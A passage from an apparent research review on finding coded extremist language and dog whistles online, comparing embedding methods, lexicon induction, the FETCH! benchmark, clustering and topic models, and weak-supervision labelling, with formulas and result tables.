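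Many of the new words are easy to decode, since 570 of the 1,401 contain one of seven common word parts. Someone who knows that "-cel" refers to an incel can guess that a "tallcel" is a tall one. Established words may also keep their meaning fairly well. In *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, de Kock (2024) tracked word embeddings over nine months of 2018 and found that they changed less for in-group words than for equally common ordinary words. A team would therefore need to add to its word list often, but might not have to revise older entries as often.

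### Looking for words in unusual company

Most methods of finding codes rely on word embeddings. A program such as word2vec is trained on a large amount of text and gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. In ordinary text, "Skype" should end up near the names of other messaging services. If it ends up near the names of ethnic groups, people are probably using it as a code.

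Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) built a system on this idea in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*. They gathered articles from two white supremacist websites, found the Twitter accounts of 18 authors, and collected tweets from a sample of the accounts connected to them. For comparison, they removed tweets containing known hate words from a set of ordinary tweets, which left about ten million. They then trained separate embeddings on the extremist text and the ordinary text.

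One type of embedding used nearby words, and another used grammatical relationships, such as which verb a noun goes with. The grammatical type was more revealing. In ordinary tweets, the closest words to "skypes" were services such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. In extremist text, the closest words included "cockroaches", "animals" and a term for Black people, though also "facebook".

The system marked a word as a strong candidate if it was more common in the extremist text than in ordinary tweets and at least one of its five closest words was a known hate word. This produced 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones that were less directly connected to hate words. Taylor and colleagues describe them all as suggestions.

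The researchers also tested whether people could recognise a hateful use without knowing the code. About fifty volunteers rated posts containing ten words, two of which were controls. On posts from the extremist collection, the majority rating matched the researchers' answer for nine of the ten words. This suggests that readers can often recognise a code from context, but the researchers chose the words by hand. Only "googles" and "skypes" were substitutions, while words such as "cockroaches" and "primitives" are insulting without any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the other 300 or so candidates.

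Magu and Luo looked for words that were out of place within hateful tweets. They started with one known code word, "skypes", and selected 850 tweets from late 2016 that used it hatefully. Their method had four steps:

1. Keep the nouns, but remove negative words, very general or specific words, and words obviously connected with antisemitism.
2. Look up each remaining word's embedding in a model trained on Google News, which reflects ordinary usage.
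3. Link any two words that appear in the same tweet, and record the distance between their embeddings.
4. Rank the words by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for words with strong links to other high-scoring words.

Code words should rise in this ranking because they are far from their neighbours in ordinary usage. "Google" rose from 10th in a simple frequency ranking to 1st, "yahoo" from 67th to 3rd and "bing" from 195th to 22nd. The researchers also searched the network for a tightly connected group of words and found one with ten members. Six were code words or parts of them, and the others included "blind" and "youtube". The method missed three codes because the news model had no embeddings for them.

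These results come from favourable conditions. A person had already found one code and picked out the hateful tweets, and the users often attacked several groups in one tweet, so the codes for those groups appeared together. Substitutions are also the easiest codes to find this way because they look so odd. "Dual citizens" appears near much the same words in a hostile petition as in a newspaper, such as "government" and "serving", so a search for unusual word combinations would probably miss it.

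### Adding information about who uses a word

De Kock's method, LISTN ("lexicon induction with socio-temporal nuance"), also uses data on who writes a word and when. Lexicon induction means building a word list automatically. De Kock applied the method to more than four million posts and comments from 50 Reddit forums in the "manosphere", a collection of anti-women communities that includes incels.

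The best version, LISTN-C, first measures how much more often each user writes each word than people do in a background collection of 40 million Reddit posts. If P(word | user) is the word's share of that user's writing and P(word) is its share of the background collection, the measure is log(P(word | user) / P(word)), with negative values set to zero. The program then condenses the resulting table into an embedding for each user and each word in every month. Next it clusters the users into five groups and averages the embeddings in each group. The word's score for a group is

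relevance = u · w

where u is the group's average embedding and w is the word's embedding. The final score is the highest that the word reaches in any group in any month, so a word can rank highly even if only one group used it for a short time.

The test set contained 1,803 words, of which 944 were in-group terms. De Kock compared the methods by average precision, which is high when the correct words come near the top of the ranking.

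| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.52 |
| Words closest to known in-group terms (word2vec) | 0.56 |
| LISTN-C, one average for all users | 0.63 |
| Best comparison of word frequencies | 0.68 |
| LISTN-C, five groups of users | 0.77 |

Starting with known terms and looking for similar words worked barely better than chance. Dividing the users into groups accounts for much of LISTN-C's advantage. Adding data on who took part in the same threads did not help. It is unclear how much the monthly embeddings contributed, because splitting the simpler frequency comparison by month made that comparison slightly worse.

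LISTN-C is less suitable for dog whistles. De Kock tested it mainly on invented words, partly because dog whistles are hard for researchers to identify. It gives each word a single score, which cannot separate an innocent meaning from a hidden one. It also excluded words used by 20 people or fewer, so it would miss a code that had just appeared.

### Testing whether systems can find dog whistles

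FETCH!, which Sasse and colleagues introduced, is a benchmark, or standard test, for discovering dog whistles. Each system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The three collections are:

- **Reddit:** 16,000 posts from 45 controversial forums, all of which contain a dog whistle according to the language model GPT-4.
- **Gab:** about 300,000 posts.
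- **Twitter:** seven million tweets from 2017 to 2022, one million of which contain a phrase from a published glossary of about 340 dog whistles.

Sasse and colleagues tested three older approaches. One used word2vec to find the words closest to the known dog whistles, then the words closest to those. Another removed a known dog whistle from a sentence and had a language model predict the missing word, on the assumption that other dog whistles would fit the gap. The third did something similar with whole phrases. Word2vec did best on all three collections, but it did badly on each.

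Their own system, EarShot, starts with whole posts. It turns every post into an embedding and, for each post that contains a known dog whistle, finds the closest other post. It can then ask a language model to list any dog whistles in those nearby posts. Alternatively, a hate-speech classifier or a language model first discards nearby posts that seem irrelevant, and a keyword program picks out the important words from the rest.

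The table compares the best older system with the best version of EarShot. Precision and recall refer to terms rather than posts. F0.5 combines the two but gives more weight to precision, because a person would have to check the suggestions. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Older system: precision | Recall | F0.5 | EarShot: precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.5 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
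| Gab | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

EarShot made a large difference only on Reddit, where every post contained a dog whistle. On Twitter it found no more dog whistles than word2vec, roughly two out of 140, and its better score came from fewer wrong suggestions. On Gab it found fewer than word2vec. It mostly returned open slurs there, probably because the hate-speech classifier kept only the most blatant posts.

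F0.5 may undervalue one version of EarShot, which had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, list the dog whistles directly. It found 60% of those on Twitter, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. A reviewer would have to check around 9,000 suggestions to find about 80 dog whistles, which would take about 75 hours at 30 seconds per suggestion. That might be worthwhile for a team that knows very few codes. Much stronger models now exist and would probably make fewer wrong suggestions.

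None of the systems found the emoji codes, such as the "OK" hand sign. They also struggled with newer terms, such as "jogger", which became a code after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, in 2020. This is a serious weakness because a team most needs help with new codes. All the answers in FETCH! are dog whistles that researchers had already documented, so the language models may have seen them in training. Systems could score lower on codes that nobody has documented yet.

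### Why a word list cannot label posts

Even a correct list of code words isn't enough to identify extremist posts, because the words can also have innocent meanings. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built *HALTT*, a list of English words that gained a derogatory meaning but kept an ordinary one. They combined nine existing lists of offensive words into 21,263 candidates and reduced these to 19 words, including "snowflake" and "curry". The 19 words have 73 neutral meanings and 44 derogatory ones, so a program that flagged every post containing any of them would also flag weather reports and recipes.

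The way they built the list also shows that language models cannot yet reliably identify words whose offensiveness has changed. The researchers asked two Gemini 3 models which of 522 words were offensive in the early twentieth century and which are offensive now. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their answers, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers combined ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both had suggested, and removed four by hand.

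Human checking also eliminated most of the candidates in *IYKYK*. Experts read ten example posts for each of LISTN-C's 3,050 highest-ranked words on each forum. They accepted 46% of the incel words and 13% of the Stormfront words. They were asked whether a word's use would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the community. But under a codebook that requires support for an extremist idea, a post can contain an in-group word without being extremist, as when a member writes about exercise or a journalist explains what the word means.

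A word list is still useful for finding posts that annotators should read. For each word, the team should record the hidden meaning, the community that uses it, the date of the evidence and an example of innocent use. Posts that use the word innocently should stay in the dataset as negative examples, or a classifier could learn to label every post containing it as extremist.

Sasse and colleagues tried to train classifiers without this reading. They used posts containing known dog whistles as positive examples and an equal number of random posts from the same collection as negative ones. The classifiers didn't identify a single post as containing a dog whistle. The researchers do not explain why, but poor labels may be part of the reason. Some positive examples from Gab and Twitter probably used the terms innocently, and every negative example from Reddit came from a collection in which all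 the posts were supposed to contain a dog whistle.

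## Why clustering and topic models mislead on coded content

Clustering and topic models need neither labels nor a list of code words. The groups they produce often look sensible but make poor labels for coded content, because a hidden meaning changes the text very little compared with a change of subject.

### What the programs optimise

The simplest clustering method is k-means. The team chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings, often at random. It assigns each post to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its posts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it reduces is

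(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

where n is the number of posts, xᵢ is the embedding of post i, and mᵢ is the centre of that post's cluster. This is the average squared distance between a post and its centre.

Density clustering finds crowded regions of embeddings with emptier space around them. The usual version for text is a pipeline called BERTopic. Geissler, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media*, ran it on 270 tweets that people had already labelled hateful. They took five steps:

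1. Remove very common words, web addresses and emojis.
2. Turn each tweet into an embedding with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small program in wide use.
3. Compress each embedding to seven numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together.
4. Find the crowded regions with HDBSCAN, which needs a minimum number of posts per cluster (here ten) and can leave isolated posts out of every cluster.
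5. Name the clusters. The language model Llama 3 suggested five names for each, and the researchers chose the best after reading typical posts.

Any code that consists of an emoji disappears at the first step.

Topic models work on word counts. In the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability that a word w appears at any given place in document d is

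P(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × β(k, w)

where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the document and β(k, w) is the probability of the word within that topic. The program adjusts both until they fit the words in the collection as well as possible. Words that often occur in the same documents therefore end up in the same topics. LDA ignores word order, so "immigrants attacked locals" and "locals attacked immigrants" are the same document.

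### The argument against clusters as labels

The case against using these groups as labels has five steps:

1. Nothing that the programs optimise refers to extremism.
2. Posts differ most in subject, platform, language and register (how formal, casual or abusive the wording is).
3. Coded extremist posts are rare, and they resemble ordinary posts.
4. The clusters therefore follow subject and style. They scatter coded posts across many groups and put extremists together with their critics.
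5. The scores that people use to check the quality of clusters do not reveal this.

The first point follows from the formulas. With the same settings, k-means produces the same clusters whether the team is looking for extremist posts, adverts or holiday plans. The other steps depend on the data, so a particular collection could be an exception.

### What embeddings capture

Embedding models learn mainly from pairs of texts that their developers count as similar, such as a question and a web page that answers it. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on implied meaning in embeddings, gives the example of "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". Such training teaches a model to group texts that describe the same thing, but few of the pairs teach it to separate texts on the same subject that imply different things about it.

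The researchers tested 14 embedding programs on seven datasets in which the meaning is partly implicit, and compared them with a count of the words in each text. One dataset contains tweets with implicit hate. The table shows the percentage accuracy on its three tasks for random guesses, word counts, the program Geissler and colleagues used in their pipeline, and the program with the best average.

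| Task | Random | Word counts | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Best average (OpenAI's larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 52.5 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Kind of hate | 16.6 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| Target of the hate | 13.4 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Average | 27.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 67.1 |

The best embedding beat word counts by 7.5 points on average, but the program from the BERTopic pipeline was slightly worse than word counts at telling hateful tweets from the rest.

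This experiment used embeddings for classification, not clustering. A classifier trained on labels can heavily weight the few numbers in an embedding that matter for hate, whereas k-means weights every number equally. Clustering would therefore probably recover less of the implied meaning than the classifier did.

The embeddings did better on the political leaning of news articles, where the best one reached 71.5%, against 41.6% for word counts. Sun and colleagues think embeddings do better when an implied meaning usually comes with particular wording. Partisan journalism may use such wording, but dog whistles are meant to avoid it.

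The clusters Geissler and colleagues found also mostly follow subject. The largest, with 123 tweets, contained racist and misogynistic abuse. Another 93 tweets attacked Donald Trump and the right, 36 were abusive without a common target, and 16 were mostly spam. The clusters were useful for comparing who reshares different kinds of hate, which was the researchers' aim. But people had already picked out the hateful tweets, so the result doesn't show whether clustering could have found them.

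### Why a rare group rarely gets its own cluster

Suppose k-means has to divide a collection in two. A group that makes up a share p of the posts has its centre at distance d from the centre of all the other posts. The average of the whole collection lies on the line between these centres, (1 − p)d from the group's centre and pd from the other. Giving each side its own centre reduces the average squared distance by

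p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The table applies this formula to a split between two equally common subjects and to two sizes of coded group. The last column shows how far away the coded group must be for k-means to gain as much from separating it as from separating the subjects.

| Group | Share p | Reduction at distance 1 | Distance needed to match the subject split |
|---|---|---|---|
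| One of two equal subjects | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coded posts | 0.5% | 0.005 | 7.1 |
| Coded posts | 0.1% | 0.001 | 15.8 |

A coded group that makes up 0.5% of posts has to lie about seven times as far from the other posts as the two subjects lie from each other. That is often impossible, because many embedding programs scale every embedding to length 1, so no two posts can be more than 2 apart. Coded posts are unlikely to be even as far away as another subject, because they copy the wording of ordinary posts.

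More clusters or a narrower collection would make clustering more likely to isolate the coded posts. Suppose posts about immigration make up a tenth of the collection and include all the coded posts. The coded posts are then 5% of the immigration posts. To form their own cluster, they need to be only about 2.3 times as far from the other immigration posts as two equal-sized groups within that subject, such as posts about crime and posts about jobs, are from each other. A conspicuous invented word might set them that far apart. But if the coded posts are spread over ten subjects, they remain rare in each.

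The formula does not apply to density clustering, which can find a very small group if its posts lie close together with a gap around them. Group size still matters, however. A sample of 10,000 posts at 0.1% prevalence contains about ten extremist posts, so with a minimum cluster size of ten, all of them would have to fall in the same dense region to form a cluster. A lower minimum would allow smaller groups but also produce many more clusters to check.

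The more serious obstacle is that no gap separates coded posts from harmless ones. The petition against "dual citizens" in office would lie among other posts about who may hold office. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) write that implicit hate is hard to detect partly because it resembles harmless text in both words and meaning. LDA has the same difficulty, because it relies on which words occur together.

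### Extremists and their critics in one cluster

People who oppose a movement use many of its words. One harmless tweet in the implicit-hate dataset calls white supremacy "pure evil", and its most distinctive words would also appear in a tweet promoting white supremacy. If a clustering method grouped the two tweets together and a team labelled every post in that cluster "white supremacist", the team would train its classifier to flag counter-speech.

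*Understanding Hate Speech on Reddit through Text Clustering*, a 2018 blog post, divided two months of text from each of three Reddit forums into 20 clusters, using a method based on word counts. One cluster from r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, covered about 5% of the forum's text and put arguments for and against net neutrality together. Another cluster, with 1% of the text, was the output of a bot that counted how often people wrote "brick". The first cluster reflected a shared subject and the second reflected repeated wording, but neither reflected a political position.

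A tweet's subject can mislead even a classifier trained on thousands of labels. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that one of their best classifiers often marked harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful, and tended to miss hateful tweets about the American right. Training on labels had at least penalised such errors, whereas clustering has no equivalent correction.

### Why good scores can hide bad labels

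A common score for clusters is the silhouette. For each post, it compares a, the average distance to the other posts in its cluster, with b, the average distance to the posts in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. The formula uses only distances, so a clean division into football and politics would score well even if every coded post were in the politics cluster alongside posts by its critics.

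For topic models, the usual score is coherence, which measures whether a topic's most prominent words tend to occur together. One version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives two words a and b the score

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur in the same stretch of text. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they do so more often. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all pairs among its top words.

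Coherence scores do not always match human judgement, even on whether a topic's words belong together. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. The researchers then compared two such models with LDA on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. They asked people to rate topics and to find an "intruder", a word from another topic hidden among a topic's top words. The automatic scores favoured one model in cases where the human judgements showed no clear difference.

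Hoyle and colleagues suggest that this may happen because word embeddings and the coherence score reflect much the same statistics about which words occur together. A topic model that uses embeddings may therefore score well without giving readers a useful account of the collection.

A more recent comparison found an even sharper disagreement between coherence scores and human judgement. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students looked for the intruder among five words, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Top2Vec, which also uses density clustering, had the best coherence scores (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but the students found its intruders only 69% of the time, the worst result of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest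 coherence scores (0.52 to 0.62), but the students found its intruders 90% of the time, the best result.

The comparison had wide margins of error, and the intruders were easier to spot for some models than for others, although the ranking stayed the same after Prouteau and colleagues adjusted for this. Another automatic score, which measures how few top words the topics share, did better. It agreed fairly well with a test in which students judged whether eight words came from one topic or two. Automatic scores can therefore be useful, but the most popular one was unreliable on academic philosophy, which, like extremist forums, is specialised and has its own jargon.

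When extremist content is coded, even a perfect coherence score would not show how many of a topic's posts are extremist. The words "immigration", "border", "citizens" and "government" form a coherent topic, which should score highly with both human raters and formulas whether 1% or 50% of its posts are extremist. Somebody has to read and label a sample of the posts to estimate the share.

### Would better embeddings solve it?

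Embeddings are improving, and recent models can detect implicit hate better than an older type of model when they are trained further on labelled examples. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained four recent embedding models this way. The best reached a macro-F1 of 81.7 on the implicit-hate tweets, compared with 77.1 for an older type of model that used only the tweet. One of the four, NV-Embed, also did fairly well on three datasets it had not been trained on, scoring between 72.6 and 84.8. Transfer in the other direction can be much worse, as the smallest of the four scored only 58.7 on the implicit-hate tweets after training on a different dataset.

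These results show that a text often contains enough information for a trained program to recognise implicit hate. But the programs learned from thousands of labels, which a team just starting out does not have. Hateful tweets also made up 29% of the dataset, hundreds of times their share in an ordinary collection.

The thesis *Beyond Labels*, from the American University of Beirut, makes a stronger claim for clustering itself. It introduces Hate-SimCSE, an embedding program adapted to hate speech, and reports a clustering accuracy of 0.58 to 0.86 on several public datasets, 2% to 15% better than conventional text clustering. The upper figure is impressive, but the lower one may be close to no result, because researchers normally calculate clustering accuracy by matching clusters to the true labels in whichever way gives the highest score. With two clusters and two classes, that score cannot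 fall below 0.5. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of hateful posts. If 86% of the posts were harmless, a program that put nearly everything in one cluster would score about 0.86.

Some newer embedding programs accept an instruction, such as "group these posts by the writer's attitude to immigrants". Sun and colleagues consider this promising but warn that a program that follows an instruction may still miss implied meaning. If the instruction works, it does so because it describes the wanted category, and ordinary clustering has no such description. The team would then have to test the instruction against labelled posts, as it would any other classifier.

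### Combining several views of the same tweets

In *Unsupervised Fine-grained Hate Speech Target Community Detection and Characterisation on Social Media*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and Villata argue for clustering because labelled data are scarce and go out of date as slang changes. Their method, multi-view clustering, combines several descriptions, or views, of the same tweets. They made embeddings with two multilingual programs, calculated how similar every pair of tweets was under each, and linked the most similar pairs in networks. A clustering algorithm then searched for groups that fitted the views at once.

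The researchers tested the method on 5,209 English and 3,701 French tweets that annotators had labelled hostile. The annotators had also recorded the kind of attack and the group attacked, which gave 26 combinations in English and 16 in French. The researchers set the number of clusters to match.

The table compares one of the best multi-view versions with k-means on the better of the two embeddings. Purity is the share of tweets that belong to the most common combination in their cluster. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

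| Method | English purity | English adjusted Rand index | French purity | French adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.372 | 0.096 | 0.348 | 0.093 |
| Multi-view clustering | 0.390 | 0.108 | 0.367 | 0.099 |

Putting every English tweet in a single cluster would give a purity of 0.18, so both methods found some structure. Multi-view clustering was consistently but only slightly better than k-means, and its match with the labels was much closer to chance than to perfect. If a team had used these clusters to label the type of attack, about six in ten English tweets would have had the wrong label.

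Shared vocabulary explains many of the errors. People used insults about disability against members of nearly every group, so the clusters mixed those groups together. Only seven of the 26 English combinations were the most common in any cluster. The French tweets attacking Muslims and Jews for their religion formed fairly clean clusters because the abuse contained distinctive slurs and phrases. The method worked best where the hostility was most explicit, which is roughly the opposite of coded language. Since all the tweets were hostile, the test did not show whether the method could separate hate from harmless posts.

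### Using information about who talks to whom

The most impressive unsupervised result adds data about communities. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, looked for the part of an embedding that reflects political ideology, without telling the program which texts were left-wing or right-wing. They used comments from political forums on Reddit for each year from 2013 to 2019, and proceeded in three steps:

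1. For each of about 1,000 political terms, such as "abortion" and "social security", average the term's embeddings across all the comments in each forum.
2. Link forums that have many users in common, on the assumption that such forums tend to have similar politics.
3. Train a neural network to predict these links from the embeddings, with a penalty for every dimension it uses. The program can rotate the embeddings first, so that the useful information is concentrated in a few dimensions.

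Between 6 and 19 of the 768 dimensions remained, depending on the year, and they predicted the links almost as well as the full embeddings did. Hofmann and colleagues then compared a socialist forum with a conservative one. The terms from the two forums formed separate clusters in the reduced embeddings, most clearly in the earlier years, but not in the full embeddings. Yet a classifier trained on the full embeddings could usually tell the forums apart, so they did contain the ideological information, but the other dimensions obscured it. This is direct evidence that clusters of ordinary embeddings can miss a real political difference.

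The table shows how often a classifier correctly identified which of the two forums a term's embedding came from, in per cent.

| Embeddings | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 94.6 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Full | 88.7 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 83.8 |

The reduced embeddings were better until 2016 and much worse by 2018, probably because the main division on political Reddit had changed. After 2016, they separated a pro-Trump forum from an anti-Trump one instead of separating left from right. If a team had used this dimension as a left-right label, the label's meaning would have changed within about two years, and the method would not have flagged the change.

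Network data therefore weaken the argument against unsupervised methods, because they supply information about people as well as text, and people with similar views tend to gather in the same places. But the method found the largest political division in the data, which is not necessarily the one between extremists and everyone else. It also describes how a whole forum uses a term, so it cannot label a single post. And forums can share users because they are in conflict. Hofmann and colleagues saw no sign that this affected their results, but it could matter more for an extremist forum and one devoted to mocking it.

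### Looking for unusual posts

If extremist posts are rare, a team might look for outliers, posts whose embeddings lie far from all the others. But a post with a rare meaning need not have unusual wording. The furthest outliers are likely to be spam, lists of links, bot messages and posts in other languages. A substitution such as "skypes" might stand out, but a well-made dog whistle should look like an ordinary post.

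Outlier detection can also produce many false positives when extremist posts are rare. In a collection of 100,000 posts with 100 extremist ones, a program that flagged the most unusual 1% would flag 1,000 posts. Even if these included every extremist post, precision would be only 10%. Outlier detection could still be worth trying for finding posts to read, particularly those that use new substitutions.

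### Does clustering avoid annotators' bias?

Clustering relies on human judgement, as annotation does, because someone decides which posts are extremist when naming the clusters. If a person reads 20 posts from a cluster of 5,000 and names it "extremist", they label the other 4,980 posts without reading them. Annotators who label posts individually also make biased judgements, but a team can compare their labels, measure their agreement and find the posts they disagree on.

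Embeddings can also carry biases. Sun and colleagues warn that programs trained mostly on prestigious varieties of English may handle African-American Vernacular English less well than Standard English. Clustering groups posts partly by register, so a cluster could consist largely of posts in one dialect. If the team labelled that cluster abusive because a few of its posts were, the classifier would learn to associate the dialect with abuse.

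### Clusters as an aid to reading

Most of these objections apply to using clusters as labels. They matter much less if people use clusters to decide what to read. Suppose 0.1% of the posts in a collection are extremist, and one cluster contains 2,000 posts, of which 100 are extremist. Labelling the whole cluster as extremist would mislabel 1,900 posts. But an annotator reading the cluster would find about one extremist post in every 20, instead of one in every 1,000 when reading posts from the collection at random.

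Clusters can also help a newcomer learn what a community talks about. In *Understanding Hate Speech on Reddit through Text Clustering*, one cluster from an anti-feminist forum contained the words "test", "frame" and "pass". The author looked them up and learned that users believed women constantly test men's composure, which they called "frame". The cluster helped the author find in-group language that would have been easy to overlook, though it did not label anything.

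Clustering also helps remove spam and bot messages, which often form their own clusters because their wording is repetitive. A person can check a sample from such a cluster and set the rest aside. Grouping near-identical posts saves annotators from reading the same message hundreds of times.

Newer methods aren't necessarily better for this kind of work. In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested topic models in a way that resembles their actual use. Annotators read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, named the category, and judged how well other documents fitted it. LDA did at least as well as two more recent models, one of them BERTopic. On Wikipedia articles, annotators' agreement about which documents fitted was 0.71 for LDA and 0.57 for BERTopic, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On summaries of US bills, it was only 0.31 for LDA and 0.32 for BERTopic.

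A team could use this test before relying on a cluster. Two people would name the cluster separately and then judge whether some posts they had not yet seen belonged to it. If they disagreed, the cluster probably wouldn't be a single category. If they agreed, they would still have to check what share of the posts was extremist, since "immigration" is an easy category to agree on.

The same caution applies when researchers use a topic model to filter a collection or clustering to pick a varied batch of posts for annotators. Reading only the promising clusters would miss coded posts in the others, so annotators should also read random posts from clusters that look harmless. They should label each post they read individually and leave the rest of the cluster unlabelled.

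## Labels borrowed from communities, accounts and keywords

Weak supervision trains a classifier on labels that come from rules or sources, rather than from people reading each post. One person can write a rule in minutes and apply it to millions of posts, but the labelling errors tend to follow a pattern, so a classifier can learn them.

### Combining several rules into one label

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, described the procedure that much later work follows:

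1. Write several labelling functions, short programs that each check a post and either vote for a label or abstain.
2. Run them on all the unlabelled posts and combine the votes into one probability for each post.
3. Train a classifier on the posts and their probabilities, so that it can also label posts on which every rule abstained.

The simplest way to combine the votes is to take the majority. Another is to weight each rule by how much more often it matches extremist posts than harmless ones. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses a formula of this kind, and estimates the weights from a small set of hand-labelled examples:

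log-odds of extremist = log[p / (1 − p)] + Σ log[P(vᵢ | extremist) / P(vᵢ | harmless)]

Here p is the prevalence and vᵢ is the vote of rule i.

Suppose 0.1% of posts are extremist, and a keyword rule matches 30% of extremist posts and 0.5% of harmless ones. The rule is 60 times as likely to match an extremist post as a harmless one, so a match raises the odds that a post is extremist from 1:999 to 60:999, a probability of about 6%. A second rule, which checks whether the account follows a banned organisation, matches 20% of extremist posts and 0.2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 100. If both rules match, the odds are 6,000:999, a probability of about 86%.

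The 86% is correct only if the rules make their mistakes independently. Journalists who cover extremism use the keywords and also follow the organisations, so their harmless posts can match both rules. If 20% of the harmless posts that match the keyword rule also match the second rule, the second match adds no information, and the probability stays at 6%. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, warn that unknown dependence between rules can make the combined labels unreliable. Their method gives each probability a margin of error.

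Snorkel can estimate the accuracy of rules without any hand-labelled posts, from how often the rules agree. The principle is easiest to see with three rules that always vote, make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both classes. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of rule i, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, and let cᵢⱼ be the agreement between rules i and j on the same scale. Then cᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ, and therefore

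a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If rule 1 agrees with rule 2 on 74% of posts and with rule 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 agree on 62%, the rescaled agreements are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁ = 0.8, which means rule 1 is right 90% of the time. But three rules that all wrongly label news reports as propaganda would also agree with one another, and the formula would overestimate their accuracy. Snorkel can allow for some correlations between rules, but somebody still has to read posts to find a mistake that every rule makes.

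Researchers disagree about how much labour weak supervision saves. In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Critics later found that 50 hand labels could match some weak supervision methods on standard tests. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that fewer than 200 hand labels were enough on four of six older tests, but found that two harder tasks with dozens of categories required more than 1,000.

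The task most like extremism detection was finding unfair terms in online contracts, where over 90% of sentences belonged to one class. A model trained only on the hand labels, even all 200 available, still scored about five points lower than one trained first on weak labels and then on the hand labels. Majority voting was about as good as more elaborate ways of combining votes, so a small team can start with it.

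### Posts from extremist forums

The most common weak label for extremism is the forum where a post appeared. A white supremacist forum supplies millions of examples, including some that a search for slurs would miss, such as in-group language and polite arguments for the ideology.

But many posts on such forums are not extremist. *Very Fine People*, Hemphill's report for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, analysed about 275,000 posts from Stormfront. A topic model put only about 25% of them in a "white supremacy" category and the rest in politics or culture. Some of the political posts probably promote white supremacy too, so 25% is likely too low. But Stormfront also has sections called "Computer Talk" and "Opposing Views", so a rule that labels the whole forum extremist would mislabel computer advice and arguments against racism.

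Forum posts can also lack the codes that members use elsewhere. Hemphill looked for the "Operation Google" substitutions on Stormfront and found that the words closest to "Skype" were "login" and "please send". "Skittle", a code for Muslims, did not appear. Hemphill suggests that white supremacists may not need codes when they talk to one another. A classifier trained only on Stormfront would therefore be unlikely to learn the codes that Stormfront members might use on Twitter.

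### Posts by known accounts

Labelling by account can supply examples from mainstream platforms, where extremists write for a wider audience, but the quality of the labels depends on the list of accounts. In *Contagion dynamics of extremist propaganda in social networks*, Ferrara (2017) started from accounts that volunteers with expertise in Arabic had reported to Twitter as supporters of Islamic State (ISIS). He kept the 25,538 that Twitter then suspended between March and June 2015, and considered their activity "unequivocally linked" to the group.

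This is one of the better lists because it rests on two separate human decisions, though Twitter suspended more than 10,000 of the accounts on a single day and may have checked some of them only briefly. Ferrara also collected retweets of the accounts and tweets that mentioned them, which made up about 2.2 million of the 3.4 million tweets in the dataset. Labelling the whole dataset "pro-ISIS" would apply that label to anyone who had written to one of the accounts to argue with it.

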